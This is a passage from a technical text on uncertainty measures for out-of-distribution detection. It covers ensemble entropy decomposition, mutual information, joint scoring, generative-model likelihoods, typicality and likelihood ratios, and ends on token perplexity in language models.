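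New-class inputs matter to both kinds of user because every answer to them is wrong. A threshold on entropy rejects some of them, but results on ImageNet-OOD suggest that it would accept many. To estimate the remaining risk, an operator needs a labelled test set with ambiguous, shifted and new-class inputs in roughly the proportions expected in use. The operator can then count the errors among the accepted answers at a given threshold.

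## Separating model disagreement from total entropy

Suppose a network gives a handwritten digit even odds of being a 1 or a 7. The digit may be ambiguous, or the network may not have learned enough to recognise it, and the entropy is the same either way. Comparing several networks trained on the same data can sometimes distinguish these explanations. If they all give even odds, the image itself is probably ambiguous. If half are confident that it is a 1 and half that it is a 7, the training data were not enough to determine the answer. Researchers therefore split an ensemble's entropy into two parts and often use the part that measures disagreement between the networks to detect OOD inputs.

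### Two parts of an ensemble's entropy

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ members and member $m$ gives label $k$ a probability of $q^{(m)}_k$. The ensemble's forecast is the average, $\bar q$, and its entropy is

$$H(\bar q) = -\sum_k \bar q_k \ln \bar q_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k q^{(m)}_k \ln \bar q_k.$$

Adding and subtracting $\ln q^{(m)}_k$ inside the sum gives

$$H(\bar q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(q^{(m)}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} D\big(q^{(m)}\,\|\,\bar q\big).$$

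The left side is the total entropy. The right side contains the members' average entropy and their average divergence from the ensemble's forecast. This divergence term is called mutual information. Suppose someone picks a member at random and draws a label from its forecast. The mutual information is how much, on average, learning which member they picked reduces uncertainty about the label. It is zero only when all members give the same forecast, and it can't exceed $\ln M$.

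Three ensembles of two members show how the parts behave:

| Members' forecasts | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Total entropy is the same whether the members share a doubt or contradict each other, but mutual information distinguishes the two cases. Neither measure can reveal an error when both members are confident and agree. If the correct label is the one with a probability of 0.01, the ensemble's forecasts look exactly like those of an ensemble that is confidently right, so no other way of splitting the entropy could reveal the error either. Networks with the same architecture and training data may well share errors of this kind.

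Hofman and colleagues interpret the split in terms of expected loss. If the true label distribution is equally likely to be any of the members' forecasts, total entropy is the expected NLL of the averaged forecast. Average member entropy is the expected NLL when the true distribution is known and used as the forecast, and mutual information is the difference between the two. Other losses give their own versions of the split. With the Brier score, disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and the ensemble's. With the error rate, it is the average difference between the probability a member assigns to its own top label and the probability it assigns to the ensemble's top label. This is zero whenever all members have the same top label.

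People usually call average member entropy aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information epistemic uncertainty. These names assume that the ensemble represents the plausible models well. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, repeat a warning from Wimmer and colleagues that average member entropy is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. In the table, the members that disagree have an average entropy of 0.056 nats, which would be too low if the label were a fair coin toss (0.693 nats). The members that are all uncertain have an average entropy of 0.693 nats, which would be too high if a better model could predict the label perfectly.

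Schweighofer and colleagues treat mutual information as one of a family of measures. Each compares a model's forecast with an estimate of the true distribution, and they differ in which model makes the forecast and how the true distribution is estimated. One alternative measure averages the divergence over all pairs of ensemble members. It equals the mutual information plus the average divergence in the opposite direction, from the ensemble's forecast to each member's. For the members that contradict each other, this is $0.637 + 1.615 = 2.252$ nats. Unlike mutual information, the pairwise measure has no upper limit, and a single member that gives a label zero probability can make it infinite.

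### Mutual information as an OOD score

Mutual information seems to solve the problem that ambiguous familiar inputs cause for total entropy, because all members of a good ensemble should give about the same spread-out prediction for an ambiguous digit. Whether it detects OOD inputs better than total entropy in practice depends on what the members predict for those inputs.

Hofman and colleagues compared the disagreement measures from the three losses. They trained five-member ensembles of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they used a pretrained network and a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around trained weights and samples from it, here only for the last layer. The unfamiliar images included scenes from Places365, house numbers from SVHN, and ImageNet-O, a collection of difficult photographs from outside ImageNet's classes. The table gives the AUROC for each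 measure:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Mutual information | Brier version | Error-rate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.678 |
| ImageNet | Places365 | 0.811 | 0.732 | 0.780 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.983 |

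Mutual information came first every time, including with Monte Carlo dropout and with a network trained on photographs of food. Its lead over the Brier version was about 0.01 or less for the CIFAR-10 ensembles, but larger on ImageNet. The error-rate version did badly with the ensembles, probably because it doesn't count differences in confidence when all members choose the same label.

A follow-up from December 2025 reports the same AUROC values, so it isn't independent confirmation. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) do caution in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that the best measure may depend on the kind of shift and how the benchmark was built, and that the result doesn't show that mutual information is always best.

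The comparison also leaves out total entropy, which can be computed from any ensemble's existing predictions. Schweighofer and colleagues included it when they trained ten-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). They tested each ensemble on the other three datasets and on LSUN, a collection of scenes, which gave 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. Total entropy and a related total measure had the highest average AUROC across the 16 pairs, and disagreement measures did worse than both total entropy and average member entropy. A disagreement measure came first for only one pair, Tiny ImageNet against SVHN. The ranking was the same with FPR@95, and two other architectures gave consistent results.

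The findings are compatible. Mutual information can be the best measure of disagreement and still be a worse detector than total entropy.

### When disagreement helps

Subtracting the average member entropy from the total entropy gives the mutual information. This removes false alarms from ambiguous familiar inputs, but it also discards part of the signal from unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar images often have weak features, which flatten every member's predicted distribution. If both members of a two-model ensemble predict (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy is 0.693 nats and the mutual information is zero.

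In a simple model, the choice between total entropy and mutual information depends on the share $a$ of familiar inputs that are ambiguous and the share $d$ of unfamiliar inputs that make the two members disagree. Suppose both members give the same confident forecast on clear familiar inputs and (0.5, 0.5) on ambiguous ones. On unfamiliar inputs, they either contradict each other, as in the earlier table, or both give (0.5, 0.5). The AUROC is then $1 - a/2$ for total entropy and $(1+d)/2$ for mutual information.

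| Ambiguous share of familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs that cause disagreement | AUROC, total entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 30% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Mutual information outperforms total entropy when $d$ exceeds $1 - a$, that is, when unfamiliar inputs cause disagreement more often than familiar inputs are clear. Standard benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, which favours total entropy. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that low noise in their datasets may explain why the supposedly aleatoric measures did so well. On data like Dirty-MNIST, where half the familiar digits are ambiguous, mutual information is more likely to do better, provided the members disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

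When Schweighofer and colleagues used their measures to separate ordinary CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones, the disagreement measures worked better than the others at intermediate severities and about as well as the others at the highest. Perhaps moderate corruption leaves each network fairly confident but leads different networks to different labels, while heavy corruption makes them all uncertain. This explanation would fit the simple model, but the experiment didn't test the explanation.

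Total entropy has a clearer advantage for deciding when to abstain, because an ambiguous input is a good reason to abstain even if every member agrees that it is ambiguous. Hofman and colleagues tested abstention with a random forest on CoverType and measured the area under the loss-rejection curve, where lower is better. With NLL as the loss, the area was 0.916 when they rejected cases by total entropy, 0.938 by average member entropy and 1.047 by mutual information. On a dataset of poker hands, the corresponding areas were 0.736, 0.925 and 0.884.

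The difference can be much smaller on clean images. Schweighofer and colleagues measured accuracy on familiar images as the ensemble rejected up to half of them. Averaged over four datasets, the area under the accuracy curve was 90.2% for total entropy and 90.1% for mutual information. They also found that an ensemble can help catch a single network's errors. Ranking the network's answers by its own entropy gave an area of 87.5%, while ranking them by comparing its predictions with those of the ensemble's members gave 88.2%.

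Disagreement measures should be most useful in active learning, where an engineer can label only a few of many examples and labels for ambiguous ones teach the model little. Hofman and colleagues found that the error-rate version of disagreement chose the most useful examples, ahead of mutual information. They explain that it responds only when plausible models differ about the most likely label, a difference that a new label can settle. But they again compared disagreement measures only with each other. Schweighofer and colleagues tested five-member ensembles and found that total entropy did as well as mutual information on MNIST and better on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, choosing examples at random beat every measure until the training set had about 100 examples, perhaps because an ensemble trained on so few examples does not yet disagree in informative ways.

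### How separate the parts are

The two parts can carry overlapping information even though they always sum to the total entropy. Neither part can be larger than the total, which is close to zero for a clear, familiar image. Both parts are therefore small on most familiar images, which makes them correlated.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet. They concluded that no existing method gave a pair of estimates that separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in practice. They also found that the best method depended on the task, so a method that predicts errors well may not be the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

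Later evidence suggests that how much the measures overlap depends on the data. Schweighofer and colleagues computed rank correlations, which measure how similarly two scores order the same images. On CIFAR-10 test images, the ensemble's total entropy and the average entropy of its members gave very similar rankings. On LSUN scenes, the correlations between most measures were low. Two measures that agree on familiar data therefore may not be interchangeable on unfamiliar data, where the choice between them matters most.

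### More familiar data and less disagreement

Li and colleagues object in principle to using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. As a model trains on more in-distribution data, the posterior over its parameters narrows, and with unlimited data it collapses to a single setting, leaving no epistemic uncertainty for any input. Photographs of new classes are still unfamiliar to that model, so epistemic uncertainty must measure something other than unfamiliarity.

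To illustrate the argument, Li and colleagues took the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear layer that classified them as airplane, dog or truck. They used a Laplace approximation for the posterior over this layer's weights and repeated the experiment with increasing amounts of training data. As the posterior contracted, detection got worse and approached the performance of a model with a single fixed set of weights. The figure plots the largest probability in the averaged forecast, so the experiment is more an illustration than a test of mutual information.

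A small calculation shows the same effect on mutual information. Suppose that, after 100 training examples, two equally plausible settings of a linear classifier assign logit gaps of 6 and −2 to an unfamiliar input. The mutual information is 0.495 nats. Uncertainty about a linear model's weights typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so after 10,000 examples the gaps for the same input would be about 2.4 and 1.6, and the mutual information would be about 0.008 nats.

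One could reply that this collapse depends on the model. A linear layer has few weights, and varied familiar data determine all of them, so they also determine the forecast everywhere else. With a more flexible model, such data can leave some behaviour undetermined. The ReLU network from the previous section had a logit gap of $4\max(0,x) - 3\max(0,x-1)$ and training data between 0 and 1. Changing the 3 to a 5 makes no difference in that range, so data from it cannot favour either version. At $x = 7$, however, the gaps are 10 and −2, and the mutual information remains 0.503 nats however many examples the engineer collects from that range.

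On this view, the poor result in the experiment comes partly from an approximation that freezes the features and covers only one small layer. An ensemble of separately trained networks can disagree about the features too. But if the data fit the 3 and the 5 equally well, the amount of disagreement depends on the prior, which is the researcher's assumption about which functions are plausible before seeing the data. A prior that strongly favoured the 3 would produce confident agreement at $x = 7$. An ensemble's implicit prior comes from its architecture and training procedure, which weren't designed to represent what unfamiliar photographs look like.

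The reply therefore weakens the claim that epistemic uncertainty must vanish, but not the claim that such uncertainty measures something other than where an input came from. If every plausible model gives the same label to the jammed sensor's reading of 10, even a perfect posterior contains no disagreement about it. But the models may disagree a lot about a genuine input that is rare in the training distribution.

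### Criticism of mutual information as a measure

In 2023, Wimmer and colleagues listed properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and showed that mutual information lacks some of them.

One of these properties is that complete ignorance should receive the highest value. If someone knows nothing about a coin and considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally plausible, the total entropy is 0.693 nats and the average entropy is 0.5, so the mutual information is 0.193. If they instead know that the coin has either two heads or two tails, they have ruled out every probability except 0 and 1, but the mutual information rises to 0.693, the highest possible value for two labels.

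Another criterion is that a measure of disagreement should depend on how far apart the plausible probabilities are, not on where they lie. If two ensemble members give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their mutual information is 0.020 nats. If they give 0.8 and 1.0, it rises to 0.075 nats, although the gap is the same. Disagreement measured with the Brier score is 0.02 in both cases.

A value of 0.193 for complete ignorance is hard to defend if the measure is meant to describe how much someone knows, but it is correct if the measure is meant to give the expected reduction in NLL from learning the true probability. Learning that a coin has two heads removes all uncertainty about the next toss, while learning that its probability of heads is 0.6 removes very little. NLL is also more sensitive to the difference between 0.8 and 1.0 than to the difference between 0.4 and 0.6, so a measure derived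 from it is too.

The criticism is more serious when people compare values across inputs, as in OOD detection. An input with predicted probabilities near 0.9 can seem less familiar than one near 0.5, even though the members' probabilities are equally far apart. Schweighofer and colleagues also list this criticism among the reasons researchers have proposed alternatives. Hofman and colleagues accept that entropy-based measures have theoretical weaknesses but find mutual information the best of their disagreement measures for detection, so a measure can fail these requirements and still be useful.

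### Why ordinary NLL cannot grade disagreement

Although NLL is strictly proper, the ordinary score can't show whether an ensemble's members disagree by the right amount. It uses only the averaged forecast for each input, and many different ensembles have the same average.

Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. The right forecast for the next toss of either coin is 0.5 for heads, and the expected NLL is 0.693 nats. The two forecasts differ only when they cover more than one toss. For two tosses, the fair-coin forecast gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of 0.25, while the stuck-coin forecast gives 0.5 to two heads, 0.5 to two tails and 0 to mixed results. If the coin is stuck, the joint NLL of the two tosses is 1.386 nats for the fair-coin forecast and 0.693 nats for the stuck-coin forecast.

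For an ensemble, the joint NLL of $n$ labels is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\prod_{i=1}^{n} q^{(m)}_{y_i}(x_i),$$

where $q^{(m)}_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to the label of input $x_i$. The ordinary score averages the members separately for every input. The joint score multiplies each member's probabilities across all the inputs before averaging, so it depends on how the members' forecasts vary together. Two of the ensembles from the start of this section show the effect:

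| Members' forecasts | Ordinary NLL per toss | Joint NLL of two tosses, stuck coin | Expected joint NLL of two tosses, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.713 | 2.664 |

Disagreement lowers the joint NLL of two tosses if the coin always lands on the same side and raises it if the coin is fair, so joint NLL can penalise both too little disagreement and too much. It is also the NLL of the first toss plus the NLL of the second toss after the model has learned from the first. An ensemble that disagrees for good reason learns a lot from one label, because that label shows which members to trust.

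Osband and colleagues built The Neural Testbed, a benchmark based on this idea, in 2021. They generated data from random neural networks and scored methods on their predictions for single labels and their joint predictions for sets of labels. Some popular Bayesian methods made accurate single predictions but did poorly on joint ones, and joint scores better predicted performance in decision tasks. This makes sense for decisions that involve exploration, where an agent needs to know which choices it could learn from.

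Joint scoring is harder with complicated inputs. Two random photographs may have so little in common that learning one's label hardly changes the forecast for the other, so the joint score is almost the sum of the ordinary scores. In a 2022 follow-up, Osband and colleagues showed that the number of labels needed to tell good methods from bad ones grows greatly with the dimension of the input. They proposed drawing two inputs at random and sampling several labels for this pair, which is easy in a simulation but harder with real photographs that have one recorded label each. Joint NLL also needs correct labels from the model's list, so it can't measure disagreement about inputs from new classes.

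### Scoring a distribution over forecasts

A model could instead report its epistemic uncertainty directly as a second-order forecast, which is a distribution over possible label distributions. For a coin, it would assign a plausibility to each probability of heads. Strictly proper scores reward a model for reporting ordinary forecasts honestly. In two papers, from 2022 and 2023, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman concluded that no loss based on single observed labels seems able to do the same for second-order forecasts.

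A short argument shows the difficulty. Suppose a score $S(Q, y)$ depends on the reported second-order distribution $Q$ and the observed label $y$. If the forecaster's average probability for label $k$ is $\bar p_k$, the score they expect is

$$\sum_k \bar p_k\, S(Q, k).$$

This formula uses only the average probabilities. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair, and another knows that it always lands on the same side but not which side. Both have an average of 0.5, so they expect the same score from every possible report. Any report that is best for one is also best for the other, so the score can't reward both for honesty.

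Some losses even reward false certainty. Suppose the loss is the NLL averaged over the reported distribution $Q$. Because $-\ln$ is convex, spreading $Q$ over several label distributions gives a higher expected loss than putting all its weight on their average. The expected loss is therefore always lowest when $Q$ puts all its weight on a single label distribution, which expresses no epistemic uncertainty. A penalty can prevent this collapse, but the reported uncertainty then partly reflects the strength of the penalty. Hofman and colleagues cite this work among their reasons for using ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations instead of evidential deep learning, in which one network predicts a second-order distribution directly. The disagreement in these methods comes from random training differences, random dropout or an approximate posterior, rather than from a loss that trains the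 network to report its own uncertainty.

Joint scoring avoids part of the problem because several labels share the same unknown probability, but it still can't identify the full second-order distribution from a few labels. For example, suppose one belief about a coin's probability of heads is uniform between 0 and 1, and another is split equally between 0.211 and 0.789. Both give the same forecast for any sequence of up to three tosses. With four tosses, the probability of all heads is 0.200 under the uniform belief and 0.194 under the other.

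## The likelihood of the input as an out-of-distribution score

A classifier's forecast doesn't reflect how common an input is, because the overall density of familiar inputs cancels in Bayes' rule. A generative model estimates that density by learning a distribution $p(x)$ over the inputs themselves, such as whole photographs. Its negative log-likelihood for an input is $-\ln p(x)$, whereas the label NLL of earlier sections, $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, scores a forecast against a label. The input NLL needs no label and seems to detect OOD inputs directly, since a low density would suggest that the input is unlike the training data and that the system should reject it.

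### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea with Glow, a type of model called a normalising flow. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into a list of numbers $z$, which should follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of the image is then

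$$\ln p(x) = \ln p_z(f(x)) + \ln\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the last term measures how much the network stretches space around $x$. The table gives the average input NLL in bits per dimension, which is the NLL in bits divided by the number of pixel values.

| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
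| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,290 nats for an image with 3,072 pixel values. The whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder behaved the same way. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped either. The effect was not symmetric, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

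These models are now old, but researchers still discuss the explanations they prompted. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed pixel variance as an explanation. In the ordinary Glow, the stretching term accounted for SVHN's higher likelihood, but SVHN still scored higher in a version that stretched space equally everywhere. For that version, they derived an approximation in which the likelihood gap depends on the difference between the two datasets' pixel variances. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three colour channels, so the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever parameters the model learns. It also correctly predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood.

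Another explanation is image complexity. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes earlier work that found a strong correlation between an image's likelihood and the size of its compressed PNG file. Simple images are easy to predict pixel by pixel. In the 2018 experiments, the CIFAR-10 model gave its highest likelihood to images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Li and colleagues offer a related explanation based on the models' biases. They argue that flows tend to learn how neighbouring pixels relate rather than what a picture shows, and many datasets share these low-level patterns.

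It is disputed whether a perfect density model would make the same mistake. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even exact densities can rank inputs wrongly. They also discuss a competing view, that the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap. If so, the true density of house numbers under CIFAR-10 is zero, and any high likelihood must be an estimation error. They reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset makes every image possible. But a density above zero can still be minuscule, so estimation error could well be part of the explanation. Their argument about exact densities doesn't depend on this reply.

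### High density and typical sets

The most likely single point of a distribution can look nothing like a sample from it. Take a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, where every coordinate is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The input NLL is

$$-\ln p(x) = 500 \ln(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2,$$

so the density is highest at the origin. Samples, however, lie about $\sqrt{1000} = 31.6$ from it, and 95% of them are between 30.2 and 33.0. The density at the origin is $e^{500}$ times higher than at a distance of 31.6, but there is almost no volume near the origin. The volume of a thin shell grows with the 999th power of its radius, and the product of density and volume peaks at 31.6.

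Suppose unfamiliar inputs come from a Gaussian with the same mean and a variance of 0.81. They lie about 28.5 from the origin, and their average NLL is 1,324 nats, compared with 1,419 for familiar inputs. A detector that rejects low-density inputs would have an AUROC below 0.001, much worse than guessing, even though its density model is exactly right.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed rejecting inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. The typical set contains the inputs whose NLL is close to the entropy $H(p)$ of the model's distribution:

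$$\big|-\ln p(x) - H(p)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

In the Gaussian example, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs would accept only about 0.3% of the unfamiliar ones.

For a real model, they estimated the entropy as the average NLL on the training images. To set the threshold, they drew many random batches from held-out familiar images and recorded how much each batch's average NLL differed from that estimate. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and every batch of ten, but only about 1% of familiar batches. Larger batches are easier because averaging reduces the random variation in NLL, so the test is better suited to checking many images together than a single image.

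The test works only when unfamiliar inputs have a higher or lower average NLL than familiar ones. With the same model and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even when each contained 150 images. With Glow trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR images overlapped so closely that no threshold could have separated them.

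Li and colleagues object that the choice of which statistic should be typical is arbitrary. In the Gaussian example, the point whose 1,000 coordinates all equal 1 lies exactly $\sqrt{1000}$ from the origin, so its density is perfectly typical. But the average of a sample's coordinates has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.032, so this point's average of 1 is 31.6 standard deviations too high. The origin has exactly the expected average, but its distance of 0 is extremely atypical, so which of the two points looks suspicious depends on the statistic.

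### Changing the coordinates

The density of an input, like that of a continuous outcome, depends on how someone measures it. A change of units leaves the ranking of inputs alone, but a nonlinear change of scale can reverse it. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible change of a single measurement, then

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Suppose the logarithm of a particle's size follows a standard Gaussian. A density model could use either the size or its logarithm:

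| Particle size | Density per unit of log size | Density per unit of size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 0.223 | 0.130 | 0.580 |

The smaller particle has the higher input NLL on the logarithmic scale, and so appears more out-of-distribution, but the larger one does on the ordinary scale. Both densities are correct, and they describe the same particles. Changing the scale would not change the correct label probabilities for a particle, which is another difference between label NLL and input NLL.

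Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, an invertible change of coordinates can give every input any chosen density. One such change makes all the densities equal, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can reject anything. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution the same. An exact density and a well-behaved distribution therefore don't guarantee that anomalies will be detected.

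Ordinary choices, such as camera settings and image resizing, also change the coordinates, and people don't make these choices so that density will reflect how unusual an input is. Inputs from a finite list have probabilities instead of densities, so the formula above doesn't apply, but a similar problem remains. Li and colleagues describe a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of breeds gives a typical dog one hundredth of the probability it gives a typical cat. Someone trying to detect other animals would want a model that only distinguishes dogs from cats.

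### A worse density model that detects better

Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that improving a density model can make detection worse. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$, and unfamiliar ones follow $N(2,1)$. The density model is $N(\mu, 1)$, so rejecting inputs with low density means rejecting those far from $\mu$.

| Model mean $\mu$ | Expected NLL of familiar inputs | AUROC |
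|---|---|---|
| 0 (exactly right) | 1.419 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 1.919 | 0.919 |
| −5 | 13.919 | 0.921 |
| 1 | 1.919 | 0.500 |

The exact model assigns the same NLL to inputs of −2 and 2, although out-of-distribution inputs are rarely negative. Moving the model's mean to the left gives positive inputs a higher NLL than negative inputs of the same size. As the mean moves further left, the AUROC approaches 0.921, the highest that any score can achieve here, while the expected NLL grows without limit.

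This is no reason to prefer bad models, because the models with means of −1 and 1 have the same NLL, but the second detects nothing. To choose between them, one must know which side the unfamiliar inputs lie on.

The same tension appears in real data. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50, with one cluster per class. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all feature directions alike, the fit to familiar images steadily worsened and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA and tested them on CIFAR-10. The flows with the worst likelihoods performed poorly at detection, but beyond some point better likelihoods came with a lower AUROC.

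Their last test used a Diffusion Transformer, a much stronger image generator that learns to remove noise from images. They scored images by the model's denoising loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, this score detected iNaturalist's images of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, although it had never trained on that dataset. Generalising well to new images helps a model generate images, but it also lowers the loss on those new images, which makes them harder to detect.

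### Likelihood ratios

If the distribution of unfamiliar inputs were known, the best score would be the likelihood ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio catches the largest share of unfamiliar inputs at any given false-alarm rate. In the one-dimensional example, $r(x) = e^{2x-2}$, which rises with $x$, so the best detector rejects large values of $x$. A change of coordinates doesn't affect the ratio, because it divides both densities by the same factor.

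The difficulty is $p_{\text{out}}$, the density of unfamiliar inputs. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that a plain density threshold is optimal if unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed. Using such a threshold therefore amounts to using a likelihood ratio and implicitly assuming that $p_{\text{out}}$ is uniform. Whether it is uniform depends on the coordinates, since particles with evenly distributed sizes do not have evenly distributed log sizes. Järve and colleagues suggest that some change of coordinates may always make unfamiliar data uniform, but finding it would presumably require knowing where those data lie.

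Practical methods use a substitute for $p_{\text{out}}$, which in the complexity correction is a compression program. Suppose a familiar photograph takes 10,000 bits to encode under the generative model and 16,000 under the compressor, while a house number takes 7,000 and 9,000. The house number has the higher likelihood, but the generative model uses 6,000 fewer bits than the compressor for the photograph and only 2,000 fewer for the house number, so the ratio ranks them correctly. In 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed using a background model trained on perturbed familiar data instead. Both versions assume that the substitute captures what familiar and unfamiliar images share, so that dividing by it leaves what distinguishes them.

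Engineers can also train a classifier to tell familiar inputs from examples of unfamiliar ones. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives an input the correct probability $c$ of being unfamiliar, the ratio of the input's density among unfamiliar inputs to its density among familiar ones is $c/(1-c)$. Engineers can therefore get the ratio without estimating either density. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies this approach to individual pixels, using a proxy set of outliers in place of the real ones. Like outlier exposure, the approach depends on the choice of outliers.

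### Recent work on features and typicality

Järve and colleagues also tested whether pixels were to blame for the early failures. They trained a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 classifier and used the resulting likelihood as the score. The table gives AUROCs for unfamiliar datasets that resemble the training data:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood of features | 87.3% | 76.2% | 52.2% |
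| Simple Gaussian likelihood of features | 69.2% | 70.5% | 70.9% |
| Distance to nearest training features | 90.6% | 80.2% | 81.6% |
| Temperature-scaled classifier | 88.1% | 80.9% | 83.7% |

In feature space, the diffusion likelihood no longer favours house numbers over the familiar CIFAR-10 images, and it detected them with an AUROC of 93.3%. This success depends on the features, which come from a classifier trained with labels and so already emphasise differences between objects. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, the likelihood was barely better than guessing and did worse than a simple Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for that many classes. They describe their density results as mostly comparable to leading methods, which fits CIFAR-10 but not ImageNet-200.

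*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) refines typicality further by using a diffusion model to compare the squared slope of the log density at an input with its curvature there. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, this statistic is $\lVert x \rVert^2 / 1000$, which is about 1 for genuine samples, 0 at the origin and about 0.81 for the unfamiliar inputs with the smaller variance. It is also exactly 1 for the point whose coordinates all equal 1, so it would not flag that point.

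Combining several statistics can help if they capture different things. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on brain recordings, includes plain likelihood, a typicality test and a method called DoSE. DoSE measures how unusual an input's combination of statistics is compared with familiar data. For flows, these statistics are the likelihood and its two components. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods from every node of a probabilistic circuit, a model built from many small distributions, and compares whole batches. An unfamiliar batch is less likely to match familiar data on all of these numbers, but someone still has to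 decide which differences should count.

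## Token likelihood and entropy in language models

A language model is a classifier applied repeatedly. Its labels are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. NLL and predictive entropy therefore apply to a single step just as they do to an image classifier. They are harder to apply to whole answers, because answers vary in length and the same answer can be worded in many ways.

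### Likelihood per token and perplexity

If a text $s$ has $N$ tokens, the model's probability for it after a prompt $x$ is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by $N$ gives the NLL per token:

$$\text{NLL per token} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{NLL per token}}.$$

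Here $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$th. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the tokens of a three-token text, its NLL is 1.386 nats per token and its perplexity is 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens at every step would have the same NLL and perplexity.

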